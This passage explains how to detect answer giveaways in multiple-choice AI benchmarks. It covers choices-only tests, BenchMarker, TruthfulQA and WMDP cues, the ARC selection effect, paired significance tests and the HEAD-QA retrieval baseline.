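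Picking the best of five rules can also inflate the score by luck. With 454 items, the standard error of a random guesser's score is about two points, so the best of five useless rules could easily score two or three points above chance. The 4.1-point lead on Perception Test is therefore weak evidence of a cue. The leads on EgoSchema and NExT-QA are each about five standard errors, too large to explain this way. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting all the rules, or by choosing the rule on half of the items and scoring it on the other half.

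Across the six benchmarks, the model without video beat the best rule by an average of 10.8 points. Some of this gap probably comes from knowledge of what people tend to do in videos, and some from cues in the wording that the five rules miss. The model may also have seen the benchmarks before, though Piercy and colleagues do not claim to have shown this.

Another of their conditions, labeled "no question", is easy to misread because it hid the options as well as the stem. The model saw only a video and an instruction to name a letter, so the near-chance scores mean only that the model gained little from choosing some letters more often than others.

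### Hiding the stem from a language model

A choices-only test is a partial-input baseline that gives a language model the options without the stem. It can find cues that nobody thought to write a rule for. Earlier researchers had trained models specially for such tests, but Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed that a language model could do them with only a few examples in its prompt.

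"Artifacts or Abduction: How Do LLMs Answer Multiple-Choice Questions Without the Question?" tested four open models on three benchmarks, including the ARC Challenge set, showing them only the answer options. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat a program that always gave the most common answer letter. The largest lead was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed which were right.

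The test is easy to run but has two common pitfalls. The first is a model's habit of favoring certain positions. Ovcharov estimates how much such a habit earns by itself:

$$\text{habit} = \sum_j q_j\, g_j$$

Here *q*<sub>j</sub> is the share of the model's answers in position *j*, and *g*<sub>j</sub> is the share of right answers in that position. On a subset of 8,128 items from judges' exams, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question. This is little evidence of a leak, because the model answered A on 92% of the items, and its distribution of answer positions alone would give a score of 28.7%. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same subset, where its distribution would give 25.0%, so it must have been using the content of the options.

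A more direct check is to place the correct option in each of the four positions in turn and average the four scores. A model that ignores the options' text then averages exactly 25%, however strongly it favors one letter.

The other pitfall is the format of the answers. When Piercy and colleagues ran the no-video test on QBench-Video, the benchmark's scoring program scored the model at 17.3%, far below chance, because it rejected letters in parentheses. A more flexible program scored the same answers at 50.8%.

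### Surface cue or inferred question

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model answers an item correctly from the options alone. The usual view is that the item is flawed, because a model that doesn't need the question can't be doing what the item is meant to test. Others think a capable model may infer the question from the options and then answer it.

An item in *BenchMarker* shows how both can happen. The options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it could notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and pick the soda can. Both routes give the same answer, but only the second uses the knowledge the item is meant to test.

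In the 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues investigated how the models chose their answers. To test for memorization, they gave the models the stem with four blank or identical options. The models hardly ever beat the baseline, so they had probably not memorized which letter was right. The researchers also had the models judge each option alone. On ARC and MMLU, a benchmark of college and professional subjects, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were probably comparing them. Finally, the researchers asked Llama 2 to write the missing question and answer it. On 43 ARC items, Llama 2 reached the right answer and its invented question was answerable from the options. In 42% of these, the invented question meant the same as the original.

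Newer models seem much better at answering from the choices alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models, and GPT-5 had the best choices-only score on ARC, 55.7%. They also classified 180 written reasoning traces from three of the models. In some traces, the model used shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When the model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures. Shallow cues were more common in the failures.

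A written trace may not show how a model reached its answer. As one check in the 2025 study, the researchers planted cues and found that the traces mentioned them. Balepur and colleagues still treat the traces as "soft evidence", which seems right.

The researchers confirmed one shortcut by changing the item. The question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer. The word-based odd-one-out rule would have missed this cue because the four original options have no words in common.

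Whether inferring the question is harmless depends on what the benchmark is for. If an item tests a fact, a model that reconstructs the question and answers it has shown that it knows the fact. Doing so is weaker evidence of ability when the item tests whether a model can apply a rule to a particular case. One item in the judges' exam asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can recognize the first as the code's wording without reading the question. This takes legal knowledge, but a judge also has to know when the provision applies.

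### How BenchMarker separates the two

BenchMarker, by Balepur and colleagues, turns this distinction into an automatic test. Three strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) see only the options. Each picks an answer and then guesses the original question, and another language model judges whether the guess means the same as the original. The test flags an item as having a shortcut if at least two of the three models answer correctly but guess the wrong question.

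To check the judging step, a researcher compared the guessed and real questions for 271 items. GPT-5, the best of the 23 judges tested, agreed with the researcher on 82% of them. A judge that always answered "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%. A second researcher labeled 50 of the items and agreed with the first on 84%, so GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher about as often as another person did.

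This validates the comparison of the two questions but not the conclusion that a mismatch means a shortcut. The test would flag an item even if the model had answered it by eliminating three false statements without working out the question. The test can also miss real shortcuts, because the model guesses the question after choosing an answer. The model might pick an option for its length and then generate a question that fits it.

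The researchers ran the test on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. It flagged 31% of the HellaSwag items as having shortcuts, along with a little over a fifth of those from SocialIQA (a benchmark about social situations) and 12% of those from MMLU. On several benchmarks, these rates were far below the models' scores when they saw only the answer choices. For example, the models got 83% of TruthfulQA right without the questions, but the test flagged only 6% of its items.

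Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten models, even though several adjacent models were less than a point apart. No model's score moved by more than about half a point.

### Two cases from safety evaluation

Giveaways matter more when a benchmark is meant to show whether a model is safe. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that much of its original multiple-choice version can be answered with two simple rules, without seeing the questions. One rule discards any option that would make another option true as well, since only one can be right. The other picks the odd one out. Applying whichever rule leaves fewer options on each question would in theory score 79.6%. A language model applying the rules scored 66.6%, against 22.4% for random guessing.

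*New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a response from TruthfulQA's creators, introduces a version with two options per question, similar in format and length where possible. It also argues that models had not been exploiting the old cues much, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new version, which has no odd one out. This is weak evidence, because random guessing also scores higher with two options than with five or six.

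The new version has its own cues. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of each answer, including its length and the amount of hedging and negation. Without the questions, it correctly labeled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% by chance. Negation mattered most. According to the project's web page, *judging by the cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This is partly natural, since the honest reply to a misconception is often "no", but it still lets a model score well by preferring denials. Namjoo and colleagues also cite Chandak and colleagues, who trained a small language model to 83% on this version using only the options.

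These results and the 6% in BenchMarker's audit can both be right, because the two methods measure different things. TruthfulQA's options often restate much of the question, so a model can easily guess the question from the options alone. BenchMarker then passes the item, even if a negation also gives the answer away. The classifier measures which cues are available, whether or not a model uses them.

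To remedy this, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. The six-feature classifier scored only 52.2% on the remaining 476 of 790 pairs.

The other case is WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Researchers use it to check whether they have kept such knowledge out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scored 46% on the biology part, where chance is 25%. Their model trained on unfiltered text scored about 50%, because they had stopped training it once it reached that level. A model without this knowledge could therefore score almost as well by preferring long answers, which would make a successful safeguard look like a failure.

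O'Brien and colleagues used two replacements. One is a subset of 868 questions that leaves out every item that three other models could guess from the options. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each option separately by how likely the model finds it as a continuation of the question, corrected for length. This prevents the model from comparing the options, but it rules out questions that require a comparison, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

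### Which baseline points to which leak

Because the baselines see different parts of an item, their scores together help to locate a leak:

| Baseline | What it sees | What a high score points to |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Stem, options and corpus | Text that states the answer, or a leaked copy of the item |
| Fixed position | Only the order of the options | An uneven answer key |
| Longest or shortest option | Length of each option | Right answers with more or less detail than the distractors |
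| Stem overlap | Words of the stem and options | Right answers that repeat the stem |
| Odd one out | Words of the options | Distractors that are variations of each other |
| Most typical option | Words of the options | Distractors that are variations of the right answer |
| Trained classifier on surface features | Style of the options, plus answer keys from other items | A consistent difference in style, such as more negations |
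| Choices-only language model | Options, plus whatever it learned in training | Any cue in the options, a recognizably true statement, a guessable question or a memorized item |
| Model without the video or passage | Stem and options | Any of the above, or a question that general knowledge can answer |

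## Comparing the baseline with chance and with models

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) is good for practicing comparisons with chance and with models because Clark and colleagues published results for text search, guessing and six other systems on the same items. Text search beat every neural solver on the Easy set. Its lead is too large to be due to chance, but it disappears when the Easy and Challenge sets are recombined.

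### The Easy set and the Challenge set

ARC has 7,787 science questions from school exams for grades 3 to 9, most of them American. None needs a diagram, and nearly all have four options. About two-thirds come from a single provider, which the paper does not name.

The researchers ran two word-based solvers on every item: the text search and the PMI solver, both using the web crawl. The 2,590 items that both solvers got wrong became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy set. Both solvers got the barometer item right but failed the item about which property of a mineral a person can determine by looking at it, so the mineral item is in the Challenge set. Clark and colleagues class it as multihop reasoning, which means combining several facts. To answer it, someone might reason that luster is the way a surface reflects light, and that people can see reflected light.

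The Challenge and Easy sets are named for how two programs did on the items, not for how hard the items are for pupils. Grade 8 items make up 41.4% of the Challenge set and 41.2% of the Easy set, and the other grades also have fairly similar shares in both. Answer options are longer in the Challenge set, averaging 4.9 words against 3.7 in the Easy set.

Both sets have training, development and test parts. The scores below are for the test parts, which have 2,376 Easy items and 1,172 Challenge items.

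| Solver | How it picks an option | Easy | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Finds the best-matching sentence in the ARC Corpus | 62.55% | 20.26% |
| TupleInference | Breaks retrieved sentences into short factual statements and matches them with the item | 60.81% | 23.83% |
| DGEM | Turns the stem and option into a graph of linked phrases; a neural network judges whether a retrieved sentence supports it | 58.97% | 27.11% |
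| DecompAttn | A neural network compares a retrieved sentence with the stem and option piece by piece | 58.27% | 24.34% |
| DGEM-OpenIE | The same as DGEM, but without its proprietary language tools | 57.45% | 26.41% |
| BiDAF | A neural network marks an answer in a paragraph of retrieved sentences; the solver picks the option that overlaps with it most | 50.11% | 26.54% |
| TableILP | Chains together facts from tables | 36.15% | 26.97% |
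| Guessing | Treats all options as equally good | 25.02% | 25.02% |

Their training should have given DGEM and DecompAttn an advantage over word matching. They learned from an extended version of the dataset that *SciTaiL* (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark, 2018) introduced. The dataset contains pairs of sentences, and in some pairs the first sentence supports the second. The two sentences share many words whether or not the first supports the second, so a network can't do well just by counting shared words.

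### Ties and chance

The scores in this table include 1/*k* credit for each *k*-way tie. The guessing program is treated as tying all the options on every item, so it scores exactly 1/4 on an item with four options. Its total is 25.02% rather than 25% because a few items have three or five options.

The rule for ties also explains why the two solvers that defined the Challenge set scored 1.02% and 2.03% on it, even though it is supposed to contain only items they got wrong. On some items, they had tied between the right option and a wrong one. The researchers kept these items in the set but gave partial credit for them when scoring. A score of 1.02% is about 12 points, which is what 24 two-way ties would earn.

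Chance is an average, and a program that picks one option at random will usually score a little more or less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy *a* on *n* items, a measure of how much the score varies by luck:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a random guesser's score on the Challenge set is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,172), or 1.26 percentage points. About 95% of guessers score within 1.96 standard errors of the 25% average, which gives the ±2.5 points that Clark and colleagues report. Any score between 22.5% and 27.5% is therefore consistent with guessing. Six of the seven systems score in this range, and the seventh, text search, scores significantly below chance.

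This formula assumes that every item scores 0 or 1. If a solver often ties, it is better to calculate the standard error from the actual item scores *s*<sub>i</sub> and their average *s̄*:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}{n-1}}$$

The formulas can give very different standard errors. The guessing program in the table scores 0.25 on almost every item, so its true standard error is close to zero, but the simple formula gives 1.26 points.

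Both formulas also assume that the items are independent. If a benchmark asks several questions about each passage, a solver that misreads one passage may get every question about it wrong, so the score is less certain than the formulas imply. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

### Testing the lead on the Easy set

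Text search beat DGEM, the best neural solver, by 3.58 points on the Easy set. This is about 85 of the 2,376 items. The standard errors of the two scores are 0.99 and 1.01 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is:

$$\sqrt{0.99^2 + 1.01^2} = 1.42 \text{ points}$$

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives *z* = 3.58/1.42, or about 2.5, which is above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Two equally good solvers would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 6.4 points.

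The two scores are not independent, because the baseline and the model answered the same items. An item that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. This shared difficulty makes each score more uncertain but does not affect the gap between them. A paired test removes this shared uncertainty by comparing the results item by item.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call McNemar's test the standard choice for this. The evaluator sorts the items into four groups according to which solvers got them right. The following split is invented, but its totals match the published scores:

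| | DGEM right | DGEM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Search right** | 1,143 | 343 |
| **Search wrong** | 258 | 632 |

The 1,143 items that both solvers got right and the 632 that both got wrong say nothing about which is better, so the test ignores them. It uses only *b* = 343 and *c* = 258, the items on which one solver was right and the other wrong. The version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is:

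$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{84^2}{601} = 11.7$$

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The result here is 11.7, and its square root, 3.4, can be compared directly with the earlier *z* of 2.5. The evidence is stronger because these solvers disagree on only 601 items. Two unrelated solvers with the same scores would disagree on about 1,135, and the test would give a *z* of about 2.5 again.

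Clark and colleagues published only total scores, so the real number of disagreements is unknown. But DGEM began each item with the same kind of search, so it probably agreed with text search more often than an unrelated solver would. The true *z* is therefore likely above 2.5, and luck is a poor explanation for the lead.

*Latent Cache Flow* (2026) shows how much a paired test can matter, using 1,150 items from the Challenge set. The paper compares two ways for language models to pass information to each other without text. One version of the new method scored 57.65%, and the rival method scored 54.00%. Treating these scores as independent gives a *z* of only 1.8 and a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.04. The paper's paired test, the exact version of McNemar's test, gave a *p*-value below 0.01. The exact version calculates the probability that a fair coin tossed *b* + *c* times would land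 heads at least *b* times, and it is safer when there are few disagreements.

Pairing doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six language models on 1,497 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Pairing reduced the standard error of the gaps between models by roughly a fifth, but five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without it.

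#### The data a paired test needs

A paired test needs a file with one row per item, giving the item's identifier, the right answer, and each solver's choice and credit. *Latent Cache Flow* matched its results by subject, question number and right answer. Including the right answer exposes rows that refer to different versions of an item. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* released the scores of all 19 of its models on every item, so anyone can repeat its tests without running the models. A benchmark's creators can easily do the same for their baselines.

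McNemar's test works only with right and wrong answers, so it can't handle the partial credit that a retrieval baseline gets for ties. The evaluator can instead subtract one solver's credit from the other's on each item and apply Miller's second formula to the differences to get a standard error. Dividing the average difference by this standard error gives a paired *z*.

Language models may also answer the same item differently each time. Miller recommends posing each item several times and using the average as its score. In an example where item difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per item reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. The repeated answers should not count as extra items, because that would make the score look more certain than it is.

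### Comparing many systems

The ARC results allow six comparisons between text search and another system, and each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. In a simulation of four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found that at least one of the six pairs appeared to differ significantly 19% of the time, rather than 5%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This lowered the rate to 4%. Of the five significant differences between the real models, only three remained significant after the correction.

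Correcting for six comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083. The lead over DGEM narrowly misses this threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.011 if the scores are treated as independent, though a paired test might well find it significant. The lead over TupleInference is 1.74 points, with a *z* of 1.2, and isn't significant even without a correction. The Easy results therefore support the claim that text search beat the neural solvers, but not that it beat everything else.

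Neighboring models on a leaderboard can also have scores too close to tell apart. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed a ranking of nine language models by MMLU score. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant.

#### The best of several guessers

An evaluator who tries several heuristics and reports the best one needs a higher bar than chance. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of *t* attempts with the best of *t* random guessers. If *F*(*k*) is the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* of *n* items right, then the probability that all *t* guessers do so is *F*(*k*) to the power *t*. The average score of the best guesser is:

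$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\,\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right]$$

On 100 items with two options each, the best of ten random guessers averages 57.5%, compared with 50% for a single guesser. On 1,000 such items, reaching that 57.5% average would take more than 10,000 guessers. Yauney and Mimno applied this best-guesser baseline to language models tested with up to 200 different prompts on small sets of questions. Of 255 results that beat ordinary chance, 56 failed to beat the best random guesser.

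The same calculation applies to the Challenge scores. DGEM had the highest of the seven scores, at 27.11%. The best of seven random guessers would average about 26.7%, and at least one of them would reach DGEM's score about 30% of the time, so there is no reason to think that DGEM was better than the others on these items or that it was doing more than guessing.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but heuristics often overlap. For example, a longer option also tends to share more words with the stem. Five heuristics therefore give fewer than five independent chances to score well by luck. This makes the threshold slightly too high, which reduces the risk of falsely claiming that a benchmark has giveaways.

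### The share of headroom above chance

Accuracy is hard to compare between benchmarks with different numbers of options, since 62% is a good score with four options and a modest one with two. One solution is to calculate how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score the solver has covered:

$$\text{share of headroom} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

On the Easy set, text search scores 62.55% and chance is 25.02%, so text search covers (62.55 − 25.02)/(100 − 25.02), or 50.1%, of the headroom between chance and a perfect score. DGEM covers 45.3%. On the Challenge set, DGEM covers 2.8%, while text search scores below chance, at −6.3%. If each item had two options, chance would be 50%, and an accuracy of 62.55% would cover only 25.1% of the headroom.

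If a solver either finds the answer or picks at random, the 50.1% means that text search finds the answer to about half of the Easy items and gets a quarter of the rest right by chance. This is only a rough guide, because a word-matching solver that lacks the right sentence often finds one that matches a distractor instead of picking at random.

When items have different numbers of options, *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark about the arts, applies the formula to each item and averages the results. A right answer then counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1/(*k* − 1), which is −1/3 with four options and −1 with two. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on industrial machines, uses the same scores and keeps negative results instead of raising them to zero. Keeping them matters for retrieval baselines because a score below chance is often informative.

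A report should also define chance. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the score of the best constant answer. For the Ukrainian judges' exam, this would be the 28.9% from always answering A, rather than the 25% expected from random guessing. The stricter definition prevents a solver from getting credit for an uneven answer key.

### The selection effect

None of these tests corrects for how the researchers sorted the items, which gave text search an advantage on the Easy set and a disadvantage on the Challenge set.

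Suppose two random guessers, rather than two word-based solvers, had sorted a set of four-option items, putting every item that at least one of them got right in the Easy set. The Easy set would contain 43.75% of the items. Each guesser gets 25% of all items right, all of them in the Easy set, so each would score 25/43.75, or 57%, on the Easy set and zero on the Challenge set. A third guesser who took no part in the sorting would score 25% on both. The sorting alone would put the first two guessers 32 points ahead of the third on the Easy set, although all three have the same ability.

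The text search in the table is the same program as one of the two solvers that sorted the items, but it runs on a different corpus. It therefore tends to succeed and fail on the same items as that solver. The neural solvers are less similar to the sorting solvers, and the sorting changes their scores less.

Every test item belongs to one set or the other, so pooling the sets removes the effect. For text search, the calculation is:

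$$\frac{2{,}376 \times 62.55\% + 1{,}172 \times 20.26\%}{3{,}548} = 48.6\%$$

The same calculation gives 48.4% for DGEM. Text search got about 85 more items right on the Easy set, but DGEM got about 80 more right on the Challenge set. The net difference of about five items in 3,548 is far too small to be significant. The next table gives the pooled scores of all the solvers, including the two used to sort the items.

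| Solver | Score on all 3,548 test items |
|---|---|
| PMI, using the web crawl | 52.8% |
| Text search, using the web crawl | 50.2% |
| TupleInference | 48.6% |
| Text search, using the ARC Corpus | 48.6% |
| DGEM | 48.4% |
| DGEM-OpenIE | 47.2% |
| DecompAttn | 47.1% |
| BiDAF | 42.3% |
| TableILP | 33.1% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

Clark and colleagues warn that sorting the items affected the scores of the first two solvers. It affected their scores on each set but not their pooled scores, because it didn't change which items were in the collection. The highest pooled score therefore belongs to a program that counts how often words occur near each other. This doesn't show that counting words is a better method than a neural network, because the program used a web crawl about 200 times the size of the ARC Corpus, which the neural solvers appear to have used.

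Pooling also gives a fairer estimate of how much the larger corpus helps. Text search scored 12 points higher with the web crawl than with the ARC Corpus on the Easy set, but only 1.6 points higher on all the items.

In the 2018 results, the best neural solver tied with text search on the whole collection. This was still a poor result for a trained network, but the Easy scores alone make the neural solver look worse than it was.

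#### The same effect in later benchmarks

This problem can affect any benchmark whose creators use a program to choose the items. Phang, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 language models and four sets of questions. They used one model at a time to filter out easy items, then ranked all 18 on what remained. No model rose in rank when it was used as the filter, and all but the weakest, which had little room to fall, dropped several places.

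Phang and colleagues saw similar signs in ANLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool particular models. RoBERTa-Large, the model that the writers had to fool in the second and third rounds, scored markedly below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored around chance. The researchers advise against measuring a benchmark's difficulty with the model that helped to build it.

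For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a more recent case, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried each proposed question on several leading models. A multiple-choice question went forward to human reviewers only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The researchers acknowledge that the low scores at the benchmark's release were "partially by design". A model from that time could therefore score below chance on the multiple-choice questions even if it could answer many other questions on the same subjects.

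### Why text search falls below chance

Text search scored 20.26% on the Challenge set, 4.8 points below guessing. If its new corpus had nothing in common with the old one, it should have scored about 25%. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with a corpus of random strings, with which the solver could only guess.

They explain the lower score by saying that the two corpora probably favor some of the same distractors. Items are in the Challenge set partly because the original search picked a wrong option or tied on them. For the mineral item, a science corpus is likely to contain many sentences about the hardness of minerals, just as the web does, so a search of either one could pick "hardness".

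As a rough calculation, suppose the second search picks the same wrong option on a share *r* of the items and guesses on the rest. Its score would be (1 − *r*) × 25.02%, which equals 20.26% when *r* is 0.19, so repeating the old mistake on about a fifth of the items would be enough to produce that score. The real share is higher if the second search also found some right answers in its corpus.

The low score is mostly evidence that the Challenge set contains the items on which text search fails. It does not indicate how the method performs on science items in general, as its 48.6% on the whole collection shows.

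### Solvers that start from the same search

The selection effect explains why text search did badly on the Challenge set, but the other systems scored only slightly higher, and none was significantly better than guessing. Clark and colleagues attribute this partly to retrieval, because all the systems except TableILP depended on a simple text search.

For the neural solvers, the search kept only the eight highest-scoring sentences across all the options. If two distractors matched the corpus well, their sentences could leave few or none of the eight places for the right option.

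A search of this kind also favors sentences that resemble the whole question. Another Challenge item asks which factor will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the right answer is competition for food. Few sentences in the ARC Corpus connect the two directly. Some describe competition as a threat to a species, and others say that threats trigger the response. Each matches only part of the question, so the search is likely to rank them below sentences that repeat more of its words. Even if the search had retrieved both kinds of sentence, DGEM would not have combined them, because it evaluates one sentence at a time, as *KG^2* (2018) points out.

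Clark and colleagues estimate from a sample that the ARC Corpus mentions relevant knowledge for about 95% of the Challenge items. If so, the solvers failed mainly at finding and combining facts that the corpus contained. But a relevant sentence may not be enough to answer the question, so this figure is an upper limit on what better retrieval could achieve.

More direct evidence comes from *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (2018). Its annotators searched for sentences relevant to a subset of the ARC questions, rewording the search queries where necessary. A neural reading program scored 42 points higher when given these sentences. The program had not changed, so its earlier failures on those questions were largely due to poor retrieval. *Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Rewriting with Background Knowledge* (2018) reports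 that the best score on the Challenge set had reached 42.32% within months of the benchmark's release.

TableILP used tables instead of retrieved sentences, and its scores on the two sets were only nine points apart, compared with 42 for text search and 32 for DGEM. This fits the idea that shared retrieval made the other systems succeed and fail together, but the evidence is weak because TableILP's tables covered so little of the material that it did poorly on both sets.

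## When the baseline matches or beats the models

A retrieval baseline can beat a trained system for three main reasons. The corpus may contain the answers almost word for word, so a search can find them. The trained system may be weak or poorly adapted to the task. Or the benchmark's creators may have chosen items in a way that favors word matching. The cause matters because a benchmark whose answers appear in the corpus may need new items, while a weak trained system only needs replacing.

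The sentences saved during the search show whether the corpus states the answers, as it does for the barometer item. While checking a sample of these sentences for leaks, the evaluator can also count how many state the answer. If few do, the baseline is probably gaining from something else, such as a preference for long options.

The evaluator can check whether the competing systems are weak by comparing them with the simple heuristics. If a system does no better than always picking the longest option, beating it means little. To check for selection, the evaluator can find out how the creators chose the items. If they used a program to filter them, the fairest comparison puts the rejected items back. Doing so removed text search's lead over the best neural solver on ARC's Easy set.

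### HEAD-QA: a win over weak systems

HEAD-QA is a clear case of a baseline beating weak competitors. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez collected 6,765 questions from the exams that Spanish graduates take to specialize in medicine, nursing, pharmacology, biology, chemistry or psychology. Candidates usually prepare for a year or more. Questions have five options in the 2013 and 2014 exams and four in later ones, so random guessing scores about 23.0%.

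Most question-answering systems of the time worked only in English, so the researchers also made an English version with Google's translation service. Two bilingual annotators checked 60 questions and found that the translations kept most of the meaning. The service had more trouble with molecular formulas.

| Method | Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF search of Wikipedia | English | 34.6% |
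| DGEM | English | 29.1% |
| BiDAF | English | 28.9% |
| DrQA | English | 28.5% |
| Longest option | Spanish | 28.1% |
| DecompAttn | English | 27.5% |
| Random guessing | Spanish | 23.8% |

The search beat DGEM, the best neural system, by 5.5 points, or about seven standard errors, which is too large a gap to be luck. Examiners wrote the questions for people, and the researchers used whole exams, leaving out only invalid questions, so selection does not explain the gap either.

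The neural systems were poorly suited to the task. DrQA used the same TF-IDF retriever to fetch five Wikipedia articles for each question. A neural network then marked the phrase in those articles that seemed to answer the question, and the program picked the option with the largest proportion of its words in that phrase. But the network was trained on SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are phrases in a passage. Many of HEAD-QA's options are whole statements, such as "Have a greater need for stimulation", which Wikipedia is unlikely to contain in that form.

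As a result, the marked phrase often shared no words with any option, and the program then chose the longest option. This may be why DrQA scored so close to the longest-option rule. If the other three systems picked out several options, they also chose the longest. None of the four had trained on healthcare exams, although BiDAF had some extra training on school science questions.

The researchers also published scores for a test set of more recent exams, all with four options per question. The neural systems did about as well there as always choosing the longest option, a rule that ignores the question. The rule scored 30.5%, BiDAF 30.3% and DGEM 30.6%. The rule used the Spanish text and the neural systems used the English, but translation should rarely change which option is longest.

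### Why the win says little about the exam

The search clearly won, but its score of 34.6% was still low, covering only about 15% of the gap between chance and a perfect score. If it picked at random whenever it didn't find the answer, it found the answer to about one question in seven.

Even this may be too generous, because part of the search's 11.6-point lead over chance could come from the length of the options. Always picking the longest option scores about five points above chance on these exams, and some ways of scoring a match favor long options.

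The search would also have failed the exams, which give three points for a right answer and subtract one for a wrong answer. In 2016 it came closest to passing in biology, where it scored 168 against a pass mark of 219. In psychology it scored 62 against a pass mark of 210. The comparison is slightly rough because of how the official exams treat their last ten questions, but the gaps are large.

The search did best on pharmacology (38.7%) and biology (37.9%) and worst on medicine (30.3%). Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez suggest that question length explains the difference. Medicine questions average 55 words and often describe a patient, while biology questions average 11. In a long description, the search matches many words that have little to do with the diagnosis.

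A win for the baseline at around 60% would mean something different. On ARC's Easy set, text search scored 62.55%, about halfway from chance to a perfect score. The way the researchers sorted the items gave text search an unfair advantage over the other solvers, but word matching can still answer most of the items in the set. This is a problem for anyone who uses the Easy set to test reasoning, and it would be even if every neural solver had scored 90%.

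The baseline's absolute score describes the benchmark, while whether it beats the models also depends on which models the researchers ran. The score stays the same as long as the corpus and settings do. Hwang and colleagues chose BM25 for their reactor exam partly because word-based retrieval is "fully reproducible from the corpus alone" and doesn't depend on a particular version of an embedding model.

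### ARC scores since 2018

The later history of ARC shows how much the result depends on which systems text search is compared with. The items and the text-search scores are the same as in 2018, but those systems have changed enormously.

The 2019 Aristo system was an early sign of this, although its eight components still included the text search and PMI solvers. Clark and colleagues counted 248 errors on 1,151 development questions, a score of about 78%. These questions included both ARC sets and 282 harder questions from twelfth-grade exams.

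Retrieval was still a weak point, because Aristo's language models used sentences that a search had found. In a sample of 30 errors, 17 had no retrieved sentence that supported the right answer. Only four were cases where the system had retrieved good evidence for the right answer but chosen another option.

Small language models don't always beat the 2018 search. *Arkios* (2026), which introduces an English and Nepali model, gives published scores for three older models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters. *Think Twice* (2026) tests somewhat larger models, including Qwen3 8B. The last column of the table combines the Easy and Challenge scores, weighted by the number of test items in each.

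| System | Easy | Challenge | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search, ARC Corpus (2018) | 62.6% | 20.3% | 48.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 57% | 26% | 47% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 55% | 30% | 47% |
| OLMo-1B | 57% | 31% | 48% |
| Arkios, with ten examples in the prompt | 73.5% | 41.6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B, base model | 79.5% | 55.9% | 72% |

On the Easy set, text search beats the three older models by five to eight points and loses to Qwen3 8B by 17. Someone who had compared it only with Pythia might have concluded that word matching beats language models on science questions. On the two sets combined, text search's lead over the older models shrinks to less than two points, which is too small to be significant. The same selection effect made DGEM look worse in 2018 than it was.

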